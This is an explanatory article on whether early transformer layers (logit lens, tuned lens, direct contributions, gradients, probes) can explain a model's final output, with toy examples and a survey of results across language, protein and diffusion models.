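# Early transformer layers as explanations of a model's final output

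## What it means for an early layer to explain an output

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of small pieces of data, such as the words of a sentence, through a stack of layers. Today's large language models and many systems that classify text or images are transformers. Interpretability researchers try to explain why such a model produced a particular output. They often look in the first few layers, because those layers take little computation to run and their contents still resemble the input text.

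Explaining an output by an early layer assumes that something measured in that layer accounts for the output, although most of the computation happens afterward. People mean at least three different things by this, and each can be right or wrong independently of the others. "Early layers" here means the embedding layer and roughly the first third of the layers after it.

### How a transformer builds its output

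Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The embedding layer is a table with one vector (a list of numbers) for each vocabulary entry, and it replaces each token with its vector. Each later layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so the vector at one position can include information from other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part is a small network that works on each position separately. A position's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer.

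Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes something and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which all layers communicate. If h(0) is the embedding and m(l) is everything that layer l adds, attention and MLP together, then after L layers

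h(L) = h(0) + m(1) + m(2) + … + m(L).

What one layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this, and they suggest it is because space in the stream is scarce. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so layers may have to remove old information to make room for new information.

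The output step turns the last hidden state into a score for every vocabulary entry. For a choice between two answers, say "yes" and "no", the arithmetic is short. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, write the score as

score = RMSNorm(h(L)) · v,

where v is the output vector for "yes" minus the output vector for "no", and RMSNorm is a rescaling that divides h(L) by the typical size of its entries. The result is the log-odds of "yes" against "no". If the scale factor stays fixed, the score splits into a sum with one term for the embedding and one for each layer. This makes it very tempting to take a few early terms and call them an explanation.

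### Why people turn to early layers

An explanation in terms of words requires hidden states that still correspond to words. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) calls a hidden state identifiable if some classifier can recover the token that the state started from, choosing among the tokens of the same sentence. The paper also notes that researchers often assume identifiability, for instance when they add up the attention a position receives across many layers as if the position held the same word throughout.

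The input token is easy to identify from its hidden state in early layers. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained a linear classifier at every layer to do this in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models built for text similarity. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle layers, partly recovered, and dropped again near the end, so word identity is lost with depth, but not steadily.

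In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) say their findings validate the common assumption that first layers can serve as proxies for explanations. They studied one 12-layer BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. For each hidden state, they found the nearest vectors in the embedding table. In the review they print, the state at the word "ashamed" stays closest to "ashamed" through layer 9. By layer 11, the word is no longer among the five nearest entries, and a punctuation-like separator is nearest. They also replaced single tokens with near neighbours and found that the resulting difference between hidden states grew with depth, except at the last layer. They interpret the small early differences as support for using early layers as explanations.

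That reading goes beyond what the experiments show. Both measurements compare hidden states with the input, or with hidden states from a nearly identical input, so neither compares an explanation with the model's verdict on the film. A difference that grows with depth could just as well mean that the later layers amplify whatever determines the verdict, which would be a reason to examine them. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model on one task, so their findings may not generalize.

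Using early layers can also save computation and storage. Reading a prediction off layer 4 of a 32-layer model requires running only an eighth of the layers. When a method needs gradients, the saving is in storing and comparing them, because computing a gradient at the embedding layer still requires going back through every layer above it. This is why methods that estimate training-data influence (how much a training example changed the model's behaviour) have sometimes kept gradients from only a few layers.

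### Early readout, direct contribution and gradient

An early readout, also known as the logit lens, applies the output step to an early hidden state and skips the rest of the model, giving RMSNorm(h(l)) · v in place of RMSNorm(h(L)) · v. Using it as an explanation assumes that the early state already shows the answer. There is a hard limit on how far this can be true at the very bottom of the model. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, only an embedding and an output step. Without attention, no information can pass between positions, so the best such a model can do is learn which token tends to follow the current one ("Obama" after "Barack").

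A component's direct contribution is the part of the final score that comes straight from what it added. For layer l, this is m(l) · v, with the scale factor held at its value for the full model. Using it as an explanation assumes that a component's own term in the sum shows its role. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes this in terms of causal inference. The direct effect of changing a component is the change in the output when every other component is held at its original value, and the total effect is the change when all later layers are free to respond. The paper shows that applying the output step to a single layer's output, with the scale fixed, measures only the direct effect.

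The gradient at an early layer is the derivative of the final score with respect to early values, or early weights. Those who rely on it assume that the final output's sensitivity to an early quantity explains that output. The measurement sits at an early layer, but the later layers take part in it. Since h(k) = h(k−1) + m(k), and m(k) itself depends on h(k−1), each later layer multiplies the derivative by a factor

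1 + ∂m(k)/∂h(k−1),

with matrices in place of numbers in a real model. The 1 is the stretch of stream that runs past the layer untouched, and the other term is the layer's reaction. A direct contribution keeps the 1s and throws the reactions away.

An early readout and a direct contribution both skip the later layers, while a gradient is computed through them. Evidence against early readouts or direct contributions is therefore not evidence against gradients. Even if gradients at the embedding layer explain the output well, that does not show that the model had already computed its answer there.

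### A two-layer example

A small invented model shows how far the measurements can come apart. It uses single numbers where a transformer has vectors, and it leaves out normalisation. There are two inputs, x1 = 1 and x2 = 1. The stream at the output position starts with x1, while x2 sits at another position until layer 2 fetches it. The layers add

- layer 1: m1 = 2·x1 = 2
- layer 2: m2 = −m1 + 4·x2 = −2 + 4 = 2

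and the output is x1 + m1 + m2 = 1 + 2 + 2 = 5.

The early readout after layer 1 is x1 + m1 = 3. All of it comes from x1, because the readout does not yet include x2. But substituting the layers into the output gives x1 + 2·x1 − 2·x1 + 4·x2 = x1 + 4·x2, so four fifths of the output comes from x2.

Layer 1's direct contribution is 2. If we remove the layer by setting m1 to 0 and let layer 2 recompute, layer 2 has nothing to cancel, so it adds 4 instead of 2. The output is still 1 + 0 + 4 = 5, so layer 1's total effect is zero.

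The gradient at the inputs is (1, 4), which is correct. At m1 the gradient is 0, because the direct path contributes 1 and the path through layer 2 contributes −1.

| Measurement | Value | Actual drop in the output on removal |
|---|---|---|
| Early readout, part due to x1 | 3 | 1 |
| Early readout, part due to x2 | 0 | 4 |
| Direct contribution of layer 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient at x1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient at x2 | 4 | 4 |
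| Gradient at m1 | 0 | 0 |

McGrath and colleagues use a simpler toy example of cancellation, in which a later step subtracts exactly what an earlier one added. A later section follows an early attention head in a real model whose output is also cancelled. The opposite mismatch, a total effect without a direct contribution, matters at least as much for early layers. In the example, x2 has no direct contribution because it starts at the wrong position, but its total effect is 4. McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed layers one at a time from a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. The early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. Early layers mostly affect the output through later layers, and direct contributions don't include that indirect effect.

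The same experiments showed that when one attention layer is removed, a later one can supply part of what was lost. A component that matters in the intact model can therefore still have a small total effect. In the invented model, a total effect of zero means that layer 2 cancels layer 1, but in a model with a backup, it could mean that layer 2 made up for the loss of layer 1. Telling these cases apart requires examining how the later layers changed.

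### Attribution, and how a flat function spoils a gradient

An attribution is a set of scores that divides responsibility for an output among input parts, components or training examples. For inputs, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines each score as the contribution of one part of the input to the prediction, relative to a baseline. The baseline is an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or, for text, an all-zero embedding vector.

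The simplest gradient-based method, gradient times input, multiplies each input value by the derivative of the output with respect to that value. For a linear model, this is the coefficient times the value. In the example above, it gives 1 for x1 and 4 for x2, which add up to the output of 5. For text, the method almost has to start at the embedding layer, because tokens are discrete and the output can't be differentiated with respect to them. The embedding is the first quantity in the model that can vary smoothly.

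Real models are not linear, so the gradient can be zero even for an input that determines the output. This is called saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input gives x no credit, even though x is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0. The same thing happens in the two-layer model if a final step caps the output at 4. The uncapped value is 5, so a small change to either input leaves the output at 4 and the gradient is (0, 0), even though removing x2 would bring the output down to 1. A gradient at an early layer passes back through every later nonlinearity, and any of them can reduce it to zero in this way.

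Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, gets around the flat spot by averaging gradients along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

In practice this takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations per example. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness. In the capped model, with a baseline of zero for both inputs, the gradient is (1, 4) for the first 80 percent of the line and zero afterwards. The scores are therefore 0.8 and 3.2, which sum to the output difference of 4.

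Completeness guarantees that the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline, but not that each one matches the effect of an intervention. In the capped model, removing x1 alone changes nothing and removing x2 alone lowers the output by 3. These drops add up to 3, but complete attributions must add up to the output of 4, so they can't match both drops. The scores also depend on the choice of baseline. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, lists zero vectors, padding tokens, mask tokens and average embeddings as candidates for language models, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically. The straight line from the baseline to the input also passes through points in embedding space that don't correspond to any word. Several sets of axioms single out integrated gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each set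 fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

The axiom of implementation invariance requires that two networks which compute the same function get the same attributions, however they are built inside. Gradients at the input satisfy this axiom, but an early readout cannot. Suppose that in a second network, layer 1 adds nothing and layer 2 adds 4·x2. This network computes x1 + 4·x2, the same function as the first, but its readout after layer 1 is 1 instead of 3. That difference is useful to somebody who wants to know how a particular network is wired, but for somebody who wants to know which inputs made the output 5, it only reflects how the network happens to be built.

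### Faithfulness, and how to test for it

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model actually computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. These highlights would help users learn when to trust the answer, but would not show how the model reached it. Explanations from early layers carry a particular risk of seeming faithful when they are not, because they come in recognisable words and so look plausible either way.

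Human judgement therefore cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful, so researchers use interventions instead. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reduces faithfulness to two conditions. The first, agreement, requires attribution scores to predict the effects of interventions. If the scores imply that removing a token will change the output by some amount, the observed change must match that amount within a stated tolerance. The second, validity, requires interventions of a kind the model was trained to handle. If a language model was never trained on all-zero vectors, replacing a token with one shows how the model extrapolates and may misrepresent the token's real role.

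The table for the two-layer model is an agreement test. The gradient passes, but the early readout and the direct contribution fail. Capping the output at 4 makes the gradient fail too.

Validity is harder to achieve. Madsen and colleagues secure it for removed tokens by training their own model on text with masked positions, so that missing tokens are familiar to it, and they hold that ordinary models offer no such guarantee. That is fair, but a researcher who has to explain an ordinary model must still intervene on it, and some interventions are better than others. McGrath and colleagues replaced a layer's output with the same layer's output on other prompts, which presumably stays closer to normal operation than zeros would. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) argues that if two replacements both remove a component's information and one hurts performance more, the missing information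 alone cannot explain the extra damage. Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model and a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails.

Deletion and insertion tests are the most common way to measure agreement for input attributions. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced them for images. The deletion test removes pixels from most to least important, as ranked by the attribution, and plots the model's probability for its original answer against the fraction removed. If the attribution identified the pixels that matter, the curve drops early and the area under it is small. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. As a rough interpretation, *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) reads a deletion area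 of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross as meaning that about 27 percent of the pixels must be removed before the model completely fails to recognize the bird. For text, the tests use tokens instead of pixels.

In the uncapped two-layer model, the early readout ranks x1 first, and deleting x1 and then x2 takes the output from 5 to 4 to 0. The gradient ranks x2 first, and deleting in that order takes the output from 5 to 1 to 0. With straight lines between the points, the areas under the two curves are 3.25 and 1.75. A smaller area means the output falls faster, so the gradient does better. However, the test uses only the order of the scores, so attributing 2 to x1 and 3 to x2 would have done as well as the correct 1 and 4.

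These tests also have the validity problem. Petsiuk and colleagues observe that if the pixels restored to a blank canvas happen to form an oval, a classifier may label the image a balloon, so they start the insertion test from a blurred image. For the deletion test, they paint the removed regions a constant colour instead of blurring them, because a good classifier fills in small blurred patches from their surroundings. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated the artefacts of a damaged input from a misbehaving model or a bad attribution method, so they looked for axioms.

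## Next-token predictions read from early layers

An early readout is easiest to check when the output is a single word. The readout ranks possible next tokens at each layer, so researchers can count how often an early layer's top-ranked token matches the model's final output. This count depends on the kind of word, the kind of model, and the readout method.

### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this kind of readout, the logit lens, in 2020, in a post called *interpreting GPT* that came out of work with GPT-2. To predict the next token, take the hidden state h(l) at the last position of the prompt, normalise it, multiply it by the output matrix W, which has one row for every vocabulary entry, and read off the tokens with the highest scores. As a formula,

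logit lens at layer l = W · Norm(h(l)).

Multiplying the last layer's state by the unembedding matrix W gives the model's actual output scores. The same multiplication is possible at any depth because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an early state has as many entries as the last one. The result may not be meaningful, though, because training fits W only to last-layer states, and an early layer could hold the same information in a different arrangement.

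In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) found the logit lens unreliable, as it gave no plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. When they gave GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, an excerpt from the abstract of the original transformer paper, the readouts before layer 21 were uninterpretable.

### The tuned lens

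Belrose and colleagues' remedy is to pass the hidden state through a learned map before applying the output step:

tuned lens at layer l = W · Norm(A(l) · h(l) + b(l)).

A(l) is a square matrix and b(l) is a vector. Each layer has its own pair, and the model itself stays unchanged. According to the software's documentation, *Tuned Lens*, representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from one layer to the next, and a map of this form can undo all three.

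Training adjusts A(l) and b(l) to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the final output and the readout,

KL = Σ p_final(t) · log(p_final(t) / p_l(t)),

where the sum runs over all vocabulary entries t. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The target is the model's own final output, not the word that actually comes next in the text. A tuned lens therefore gives roughly the best guess at the final output that such a simple map can extract from h(l). Belrose and colleagues found that its predictions fit real text much better than the logit lens's do, and that they tend to converge smoothly on the final output from layer to layer.

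When a state contains nothing useful, the matrix can't contribute anything, so this training keeps the divergence low through the vector b(l) alone, by making it reproduce the model's average output. The readout is then close to a table of word frequencies, with something like "the" or a comma ranked first whatever the prompt was.

### Frequent words come first

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used tuned lenses to follow predictions through GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They cut paragraphs of English Wikipedia at random points, gave each model the text before the cut, and recorded the top-ranked token at every layer. They sorted each vocabulary into four groups by how often its tokens occur in Wikipedia. The ten most frequent tokens make up 23 to 25 percent of the text, the next 90 make up 16 to 20 percent, the next 900 make up 16 to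 21 percent, and the rest make up 35 to 40 percent.

After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most frequent tokens in more than 75 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent at the final layer. Tokens outside the thousand most frequent rose from about 10 percent of top-ranked tokens in early layers to roughly 40 percent at the final layer.

Most early predictions changed by the final layer. In Pythia-6.9B, this happened to almost 80 percent of the first-layer predictions that were among the ten most frequent tokens, and to nearly all of those outside the top hundred. Results for Llama3-8B were similar. Gupta and colleagues put the share of all early-layer predictions that change at roughly 60 to 80 percent in one passage and more than 80 percent in another. The higher figure must be about right for Pythia's first layer, because most predictions there are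 top-ten tokens, which change almost 80 percent of the time, and the rest change more often.

They call this pattern "Guess-then-Refine". In the first layers, attention has gathered little of the context, and they say most factual knowledge is in the middle layers, so the best available guess is a word that is common everywhere. About a fifth of the first-layer predictions from the most frequent group remain the final prediction. A lens that always returned "the" would probably do worse, since "the" makes up only 4 to 5 percent of the text. The extra accuracy most likely comes from the current token itself, since even a model with no layers can learn which words tend to follow each word.

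Gupta and colleagues also grouped the predictions by part of speech. When the final token was a determiner such as "the", it first ranked top around layer 5 on average in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each. Nouns, verbs and adjectives did so at about layer 20. At layer 10, the readout was almost twice as likely to match the final token if that token was a function word or punctuation mark rather than a content word.

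These comparisons start from the final token, which a person looking at layer 5 does not have. A readout that mostly returns frequent words will match the final token more often when that token is a frequent word. But someone who sees "the" at the top of a first-layer readout should still expect the model to output a different token about four times out of five.

Factual answers reach the top rank in later layers than function words do. Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in" and kept only those that the model answered correctly. One-token answers first reached the top rank around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B. For three-token answers in Pythia, the first token reached the top rank around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The third token is easier to predict because the first two are already in the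 prompt, as with "City" after "New York", but even it reached the top rank just past the first third of the model.

### One prompt, layer by layer

Gupta and colleagues print the top two tokens at each layer for a prompt that asks Llama3-8B to label a film review as positive or negative. With layers counted from 0, the top token is "neighborhood" at layer 6, a line break from layer 7 to layer 14, and the number 289 at layer 15. The word "neutral", which is not a permitted answer, is second at layer 18. "Positive" is the top token from layer 19 through layer 29, but "negative" is not second until layer 29.

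Nothing read from the first third of the model relates to the answer, or even to film reviews. The "positive" at layer 19 may not reflect a verdict on this review either. On the same task in Pythia-6.9B, "positive" was on average the preferred label at every depth until the last layer. If Llama3-8B has a similar default, "positive" might have appeared at layer 19 for a hostile review too. The readout would show a verdict only if it differed between reviews that end up with different labels.

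### Protein models agree with themselves earlier

In models trained on data other than ordinary text, a layer's top prediction can match the final one much earlier in the network. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) studied 26 models from seven families of protein language models, which predict either the next amino acid in a chain or a hidden one. They trained tuned lenses for these models on protein sequences and compared each layer's top prediction with the final one on 40 proteins.

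In many of the models, agreement was already fairly high in early layers and stayed fairly stable through much of the network. The KL divergence from the final output fell mostly in the later layers. Siji and colleagues conclude that the top prediction is "often fixed well before the last layer", and that the later layers mainly adjust the model's confidence in each option.

Part of this agreement is due to the small alphabet. There are only about 20 amino acids, so a random guess is right about 5 percent of the time, and a lens that has learned only which amino acids are common will do better than that. The same agreement rate would mean far more with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Agreement well before the last layer also doesn't imply agreement in the first third of the layers. In ESM2, a widely used model family, agreement was lower in early layers, and the larger versions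 made their biggest gains near the end.

Siji and colleagues also skipped single layers at some positions in a protein and measured how much the later hidden states changed at other positions. In most model families, skipping an early layer caused a large change and skipping a late one caused little. This gives a stronger reason to look for the causes of an output in early layers than agreement rates alone could. The exception was ESM3, which takes a protein's structure as well as its sequence. Skipping layers in its first half had relatively little effect. How well it predicted the effects of mutations, scored from each layer's readout, also changed little over the first 60 percent of its depth.

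### Gradual and abrupt predictions in diffusion models

A diffusion language model starts from a text in which every token is masked and fills it in over many steps, working on all positions at once. A readout can therefore come too early in two ways, in the layers or in the steps. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, measured how often the readout at each layer and step matched the token in the finished text. For MDLM, a model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers numbered from 0, agreement rose steadily in both directions:

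| MDLM layer | First step | Halfway | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 11.3% | 20.9% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 37.9% | 54.9% |
| 8 | 3.8% | 53.3% | 77.4% |
| 11 | 3.6% | 60.1% | 86.9% |

These figures include positions the model has already filled in, where the answer is part of the input. At positions still masked, agreement at the last layer was only 53.1 percent.

Predictions also formed gradually in SEDD, which is the same size. In the two large models they formed abruptly, at layer 22 of 28 in DREAM (7 billion parameters) and at layer 26 of 32 in LLaDA (8 billion parameters). If that is right, a readout from an early layer is close to useless in the large models, however late in the process one takes it.

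I would be careful about comparing the small and large models, because Zhou and colleagues read them differently. For the two large models, they only multiplied the hidden state by the output matrix. For the two small ones, they also applied the model's full output step, which takes into account how much of the text is still masked. On MDLM, one of the small models, multiplication alone never got above about 8 percent agreement at any layer or step, while the full output step reached 87 percent. The large models, DREAM and LLaDA, have no comparable conditioning on the masking level, so multiplication alone suits them better, and it reached 93 and 100 percent in their late layers. It could still have missed predictions that their earlier layers held in another form. A tuned lens on DREAM and LLaDA would help to settle this.

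### Blaming the lens

The main objection to early readouts is that a poor one may show only that the lens can't decode the hidden state. In MDLM, agreement rose from 8 to 87 percent when the researchers changed how they read the hidden states but left the states themselves unchanged.

The same problem affects the finding about frequent words. When Gupta and colleagues repeated their measurement with the logit lens, they got the opposite result, with most of the top-ranked tokens in early layers falling outside the thousand most frequent. They attribute this to the logit lens, probably correctly, since a lens that cannot decode a state returns more or less arbitrary tokens, and most of the vocabulary is rare. But a tuned lens returns frequent tokens when it can't extract any information from a state, so its result needs checking too.

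One of three checks on the tuned lens compares its predictions with the model's, averaged over many prompts. In early layers, the lens gives frequent tokens about the same average probability as the model does in its final output, so it does not inflate them. I don't find this very informative, because training the lens to minimise the KL divergence between its predictions and the final output pushes the averages together whether or not the early-layer state contains any information about the next token.

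Their second argument is that frequent tokens dominate only in early layers, although the training objective is the same at every layer. This rules out a lens that is biased toward frequent tokens everywhere, but not one that predicts them wherever the state contains little usable information.

In the third and strongest check, they retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B with the contribution of the token "the" to the training objective cut by a factor of 1,000, so that it counted about as much as a much rarer word. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers, although it should have dropped if its rank had come only from its weight in training. Another explanation is still possible, because the output vector for "the" may resemble those of other frequent tokens, whose weight did not change. In that case, a lens that raises their scores would also raise the score of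 "the".

I think early-layer readouts show only that, at the position where the model is about to predict the next token, early states contain too little information for a simple map to do much better than predicting common words. They don't show that the model tentatively predicts "the" at layer 1 and later revises that prediction. For that to be true, later layers would have to use the early state as a tentative prediction, and no readout can show that they do.

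Gupta and colleagues have better evidence about the middle of the model because they tested the tuned lens against an intervention. They took the hidden state at the last position of a film-review prompt and put it in the same place while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. When they did this in early layers of Pythia-6.9B, the model still answered with a letter from A to D. Beyond a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. In three of the four models, this depth matched the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the permitted answers at the top. In the fourth, Llama3-8B, the lens did this only at a later layer, because "neutral" or a lowercase letter took one of the top places.

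### What a trained map can add

A tuned lens can also err in the other direction and find a prediction that the model has not yet formed. In the two-layer model with inputs x1 and x2, the stream at the output position holds 3·x1 after layer 1, and the final output is x1 + 4·x2. If x2 always equals x1 in the examples used to train the lens, the output is always 5·x1, so the lens learns to multiply the early state by 5/3 and predicts these outputs perfectly.

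Yet x2, which accounts for four fifths of the output, has not reached that position. Because x1 and x2 went together in the lens's training data, the lens predicts x2's contribution from x1. If we set x2 to 0 and leave x1 at 1, the lens still predicts 5, but the model outputs 1.

Text is full of such regularities, and a map trained on enough text can exploit them. In their survey of interpretability methods in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also warn that the readout may hide intermediate steps of the computation because training pulls it towards the final output. They cite evidence that the tuned lens skips such steps more than the logit lens does.

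Belrose and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information that the tuned lens reads. They found that the features with the most influence on the lens's output also influence the model's output. This is evidence that the lens doesn't rely entirely on coincidental correlations. But the lens could still misstate how much a feature matters, as in the example, where x1 influences both the lens and the model but has five times as much influence in the lens.

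The Jacobian lens, a newer method that Barez and colleagues describe, replaces the tuned lens's learned map, which is trained to imitate the output, with a matrix J(l) derived from the model itself. J(l) is the derivative of the last-layer state with respect to h(l), averaged over many prompts and positions, so the readout reflects which tokens a state tends to promote through the later layers. In early layers the results are noisy and hard to interpret. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens worked best between about 38 and 92 percent of the depth. These results don't rule out that early layers carry information about the output, since an average derivative is a crude summary of the many nonlinear layers above them. But nobody can yet use the lens to get reliable readouts from the first third of a model.

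### Predicting an output without explaining it

Early readouts best predict the final output for amino acids in many protein models, and for function words and punctuation in ordinary language models. The later tokens of a name that the model has already begun become readable at somewhat deeper layers. The first third of the model is too early for most content words, the first token of a fact, and the verdict on a film review. Judging by the bare readout, it is also too early in large diffusion models. A researcher who wants to save computation by stopping at an early layer can measure how often the early readout matches the final output on their task and decide whether that is good enough, without a theory of what the early state is for.

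A hidden state can affect the output in ways that its top-ranked token doesn't reveal, so an explanation needs more than that token. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the logit lens at layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the hidden state at the word "Tower". Copying that state into the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" changed the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", not to "France" as the top token would suggest.

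In the film-review experiment, by contrast, later layers seem to make up for whatever is in the early state. Gupta and colleagues replaced the entire hidden state at the last position in early layers with one from a different task, and the model still answered with a letter. The later layers must have picked up the permitted answers from the rest of the prompt. The test shows only that the model still gave the same kind of answer, not that it chose the same letter. But if the model can find the permitted answers without its original early state at that position, a readout of that state doesn't explain where those answers came from, even when the readout's top token is correct.

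## Correct answers that early layers hold and the output loses

Researchers use the logit lens and the tuned lens to look for a model's next word in an early hidden state. An early state can also contain the information needed for a correct answer in a form these lenses miss, even when the model outputs a wrong one. Letter counting is a convenient example because the right answer is never in dispute and many language models get it wrong.

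### Counting the letters in a word

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, gave models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the answer. They tested Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and LLaMA 3 models, all from 2024, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The correct answers to the 10,000 prompts were split equally among 1, 2 and 3. The base models got about a third right, roughly the same as random guessing.

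The models' answers hardly depended on the word. Qwen and Gemma answered 1 almost every time, while LLaMA spread its answers about evenly over the three counts. Most of the instruction-tuned versions alternated between 1 and 2, with about 40 percent accuracy.

To find out whether the count was present inside the models anyway, Datta and colleagues used linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states. It computes

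z = W · h,

where h is the hidden state and W is a matrix with one row for each possible count. The row with the highest value in z gives the probe's prediction. Training adjusts W and leaves the language model alone. Each letter and each layer had its own probe. The examples for the letter p, for instance, were 1,000 words without a p, 1,000 words with one, and so on for as long as there were 1,000 words with that count. No word appeared in both the training and the test examples, so a probe could not succeed by memorising words.

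In Qwen2.5-3B, probes on individual tokens were more than 90 percent accurate in the initial layers. At the last token of the word, where a probe has to give the count for the whole word, accuracy stayed above 80 percent, and the other models had similar results in most layers. At the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer, accuracy was below 80 percent at every layer. Probes could decode the count whether or not the model answered correctly.

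The word "apple" has two p's, but when asked how many, Qwen2.5-3B will almost certainly answer 1. If the probe for p does as well on "apple" as it does on average, it returns 2 from the first layers onward.

The embedding of "apple" contains information about the word's spelling, but it cannot contain the answer to a question about p, because it is the same vector whether the prompt asks about p, l or z. The probe for p finds the number of p's because the researchers trained it to do that, so they supplied the letter in the question. Datta and colleagues conclude that models often compute the correct answer internally and fail to express it, but this is too strong for the earliest layers.

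Later layers could combine the spelling with the question, but separate probes for each letter can't show whether they do. A better test would be a single probe for all letters. On the word "apple", it would have to return 2 when the question is about p and 1 when the question is about l.

An average accuracy of 80 percent over the alphabet is less impressive than 80 percent on the model's choice between 1, 2 and 3. The average includes rare letters, which may have only two classes, zero and one, so guessing is right half the time.

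### Why decodable does not mean used

Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, a and b, and the later layers compute 3a without using b. A probe can recover b perfectly, yet changing b never changes the output. Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so they can hold a lot of information that later layers don't use, or use for some other purpose.

To show that a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in models that judged how much blame a person deserved for a bad outcome. The researchers trained probes for factors such as whether the person acted intentionally and whether the person could have foreseen the harm. They then shifted the hidden state along a probe's direction and checked whether the judgment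 changed. As controls, they made shifts of the same size in a random direction and in the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels. The probes could decode some of the factors, and the shifts affected the judgments in ways consistent with psychological theories of blame.

The same test would work for letter counting. One could shift the state at "apple" towards the probe's direction for 3 and see whether the model becomes more likely to answer 3. Datta and colleagues did not try this, so their probes show that the count can be recovered, but not whether the model uses it.

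### Where a concept forms

Decoding information at a layer is also weak evidence that the layer computed it, because the residual stream carries forward what earlier layers added. If layer 3 encodes that a sentence is toxic, a probe may detect toxicity at layer 20 even if layers 4 to 20 computed nothing about toxicity.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, therefore look for the layer where the probe's score rises fastest. Their probe direction θ is the average hidden state for positive examples (toxic sentences, say) minus the average for negative examples, scaled to length 1. The score at layer l is

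S(l) = θ(l) · h(l),

averaged over the positive examples. The layer with the largest increase S(l) − S(l−1) is what they call the belief layer, and they require its probe accuracy to be within 2 to 8 percent of the best. Suppose a probe is 90 percent accurate at every layer from 5 to 9, and its scores there are 10, 11, 12, 30 and 31. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer any of these layers, but the steepest rise picks out layer 8.

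In Gemma-2-2B, toxicity could be decoded from early layers, but its score rose most steeply at layer 22, near the end of the model. The belief layer was 21 for sentiment, 15 for a contrast between multi-step reasoning and simple recall, and 14 for the truth of factual statements. All four layers come after the first third of the model.

The criterion has two weaknesses. The score is a dot product, so it also rises when hidden states get longer, even if the two classes are no easier to tell apart. And because some rise is always the steepest, the criterion selects a layer even in models that barely represent the concept. For truthfulness in Llama-3.2-1B, it selected layer 1, where the probe was 55.2 percent accurate on a two-way choice.

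Circuit tracing can show what a steep rise depends on. Palit and colleagues replaced the model's MLPs with a substitute built from many small features, only a few of which are active at once. They then traced how each active feature affects the probe's score, rather than the usual next-token score, so the resulting graph contains the features that make a concept decodable.

Two features in layer 0 carried most of the signal for toxicity. One responds to insults about mental capacity and the other to expletives and slurs, and each was present in about half of the prompts. The toxicity score rises fastest at layer 22, but much of what determines it is already present at layer 0, so examining only the layer with the steepest rise would miss these features.

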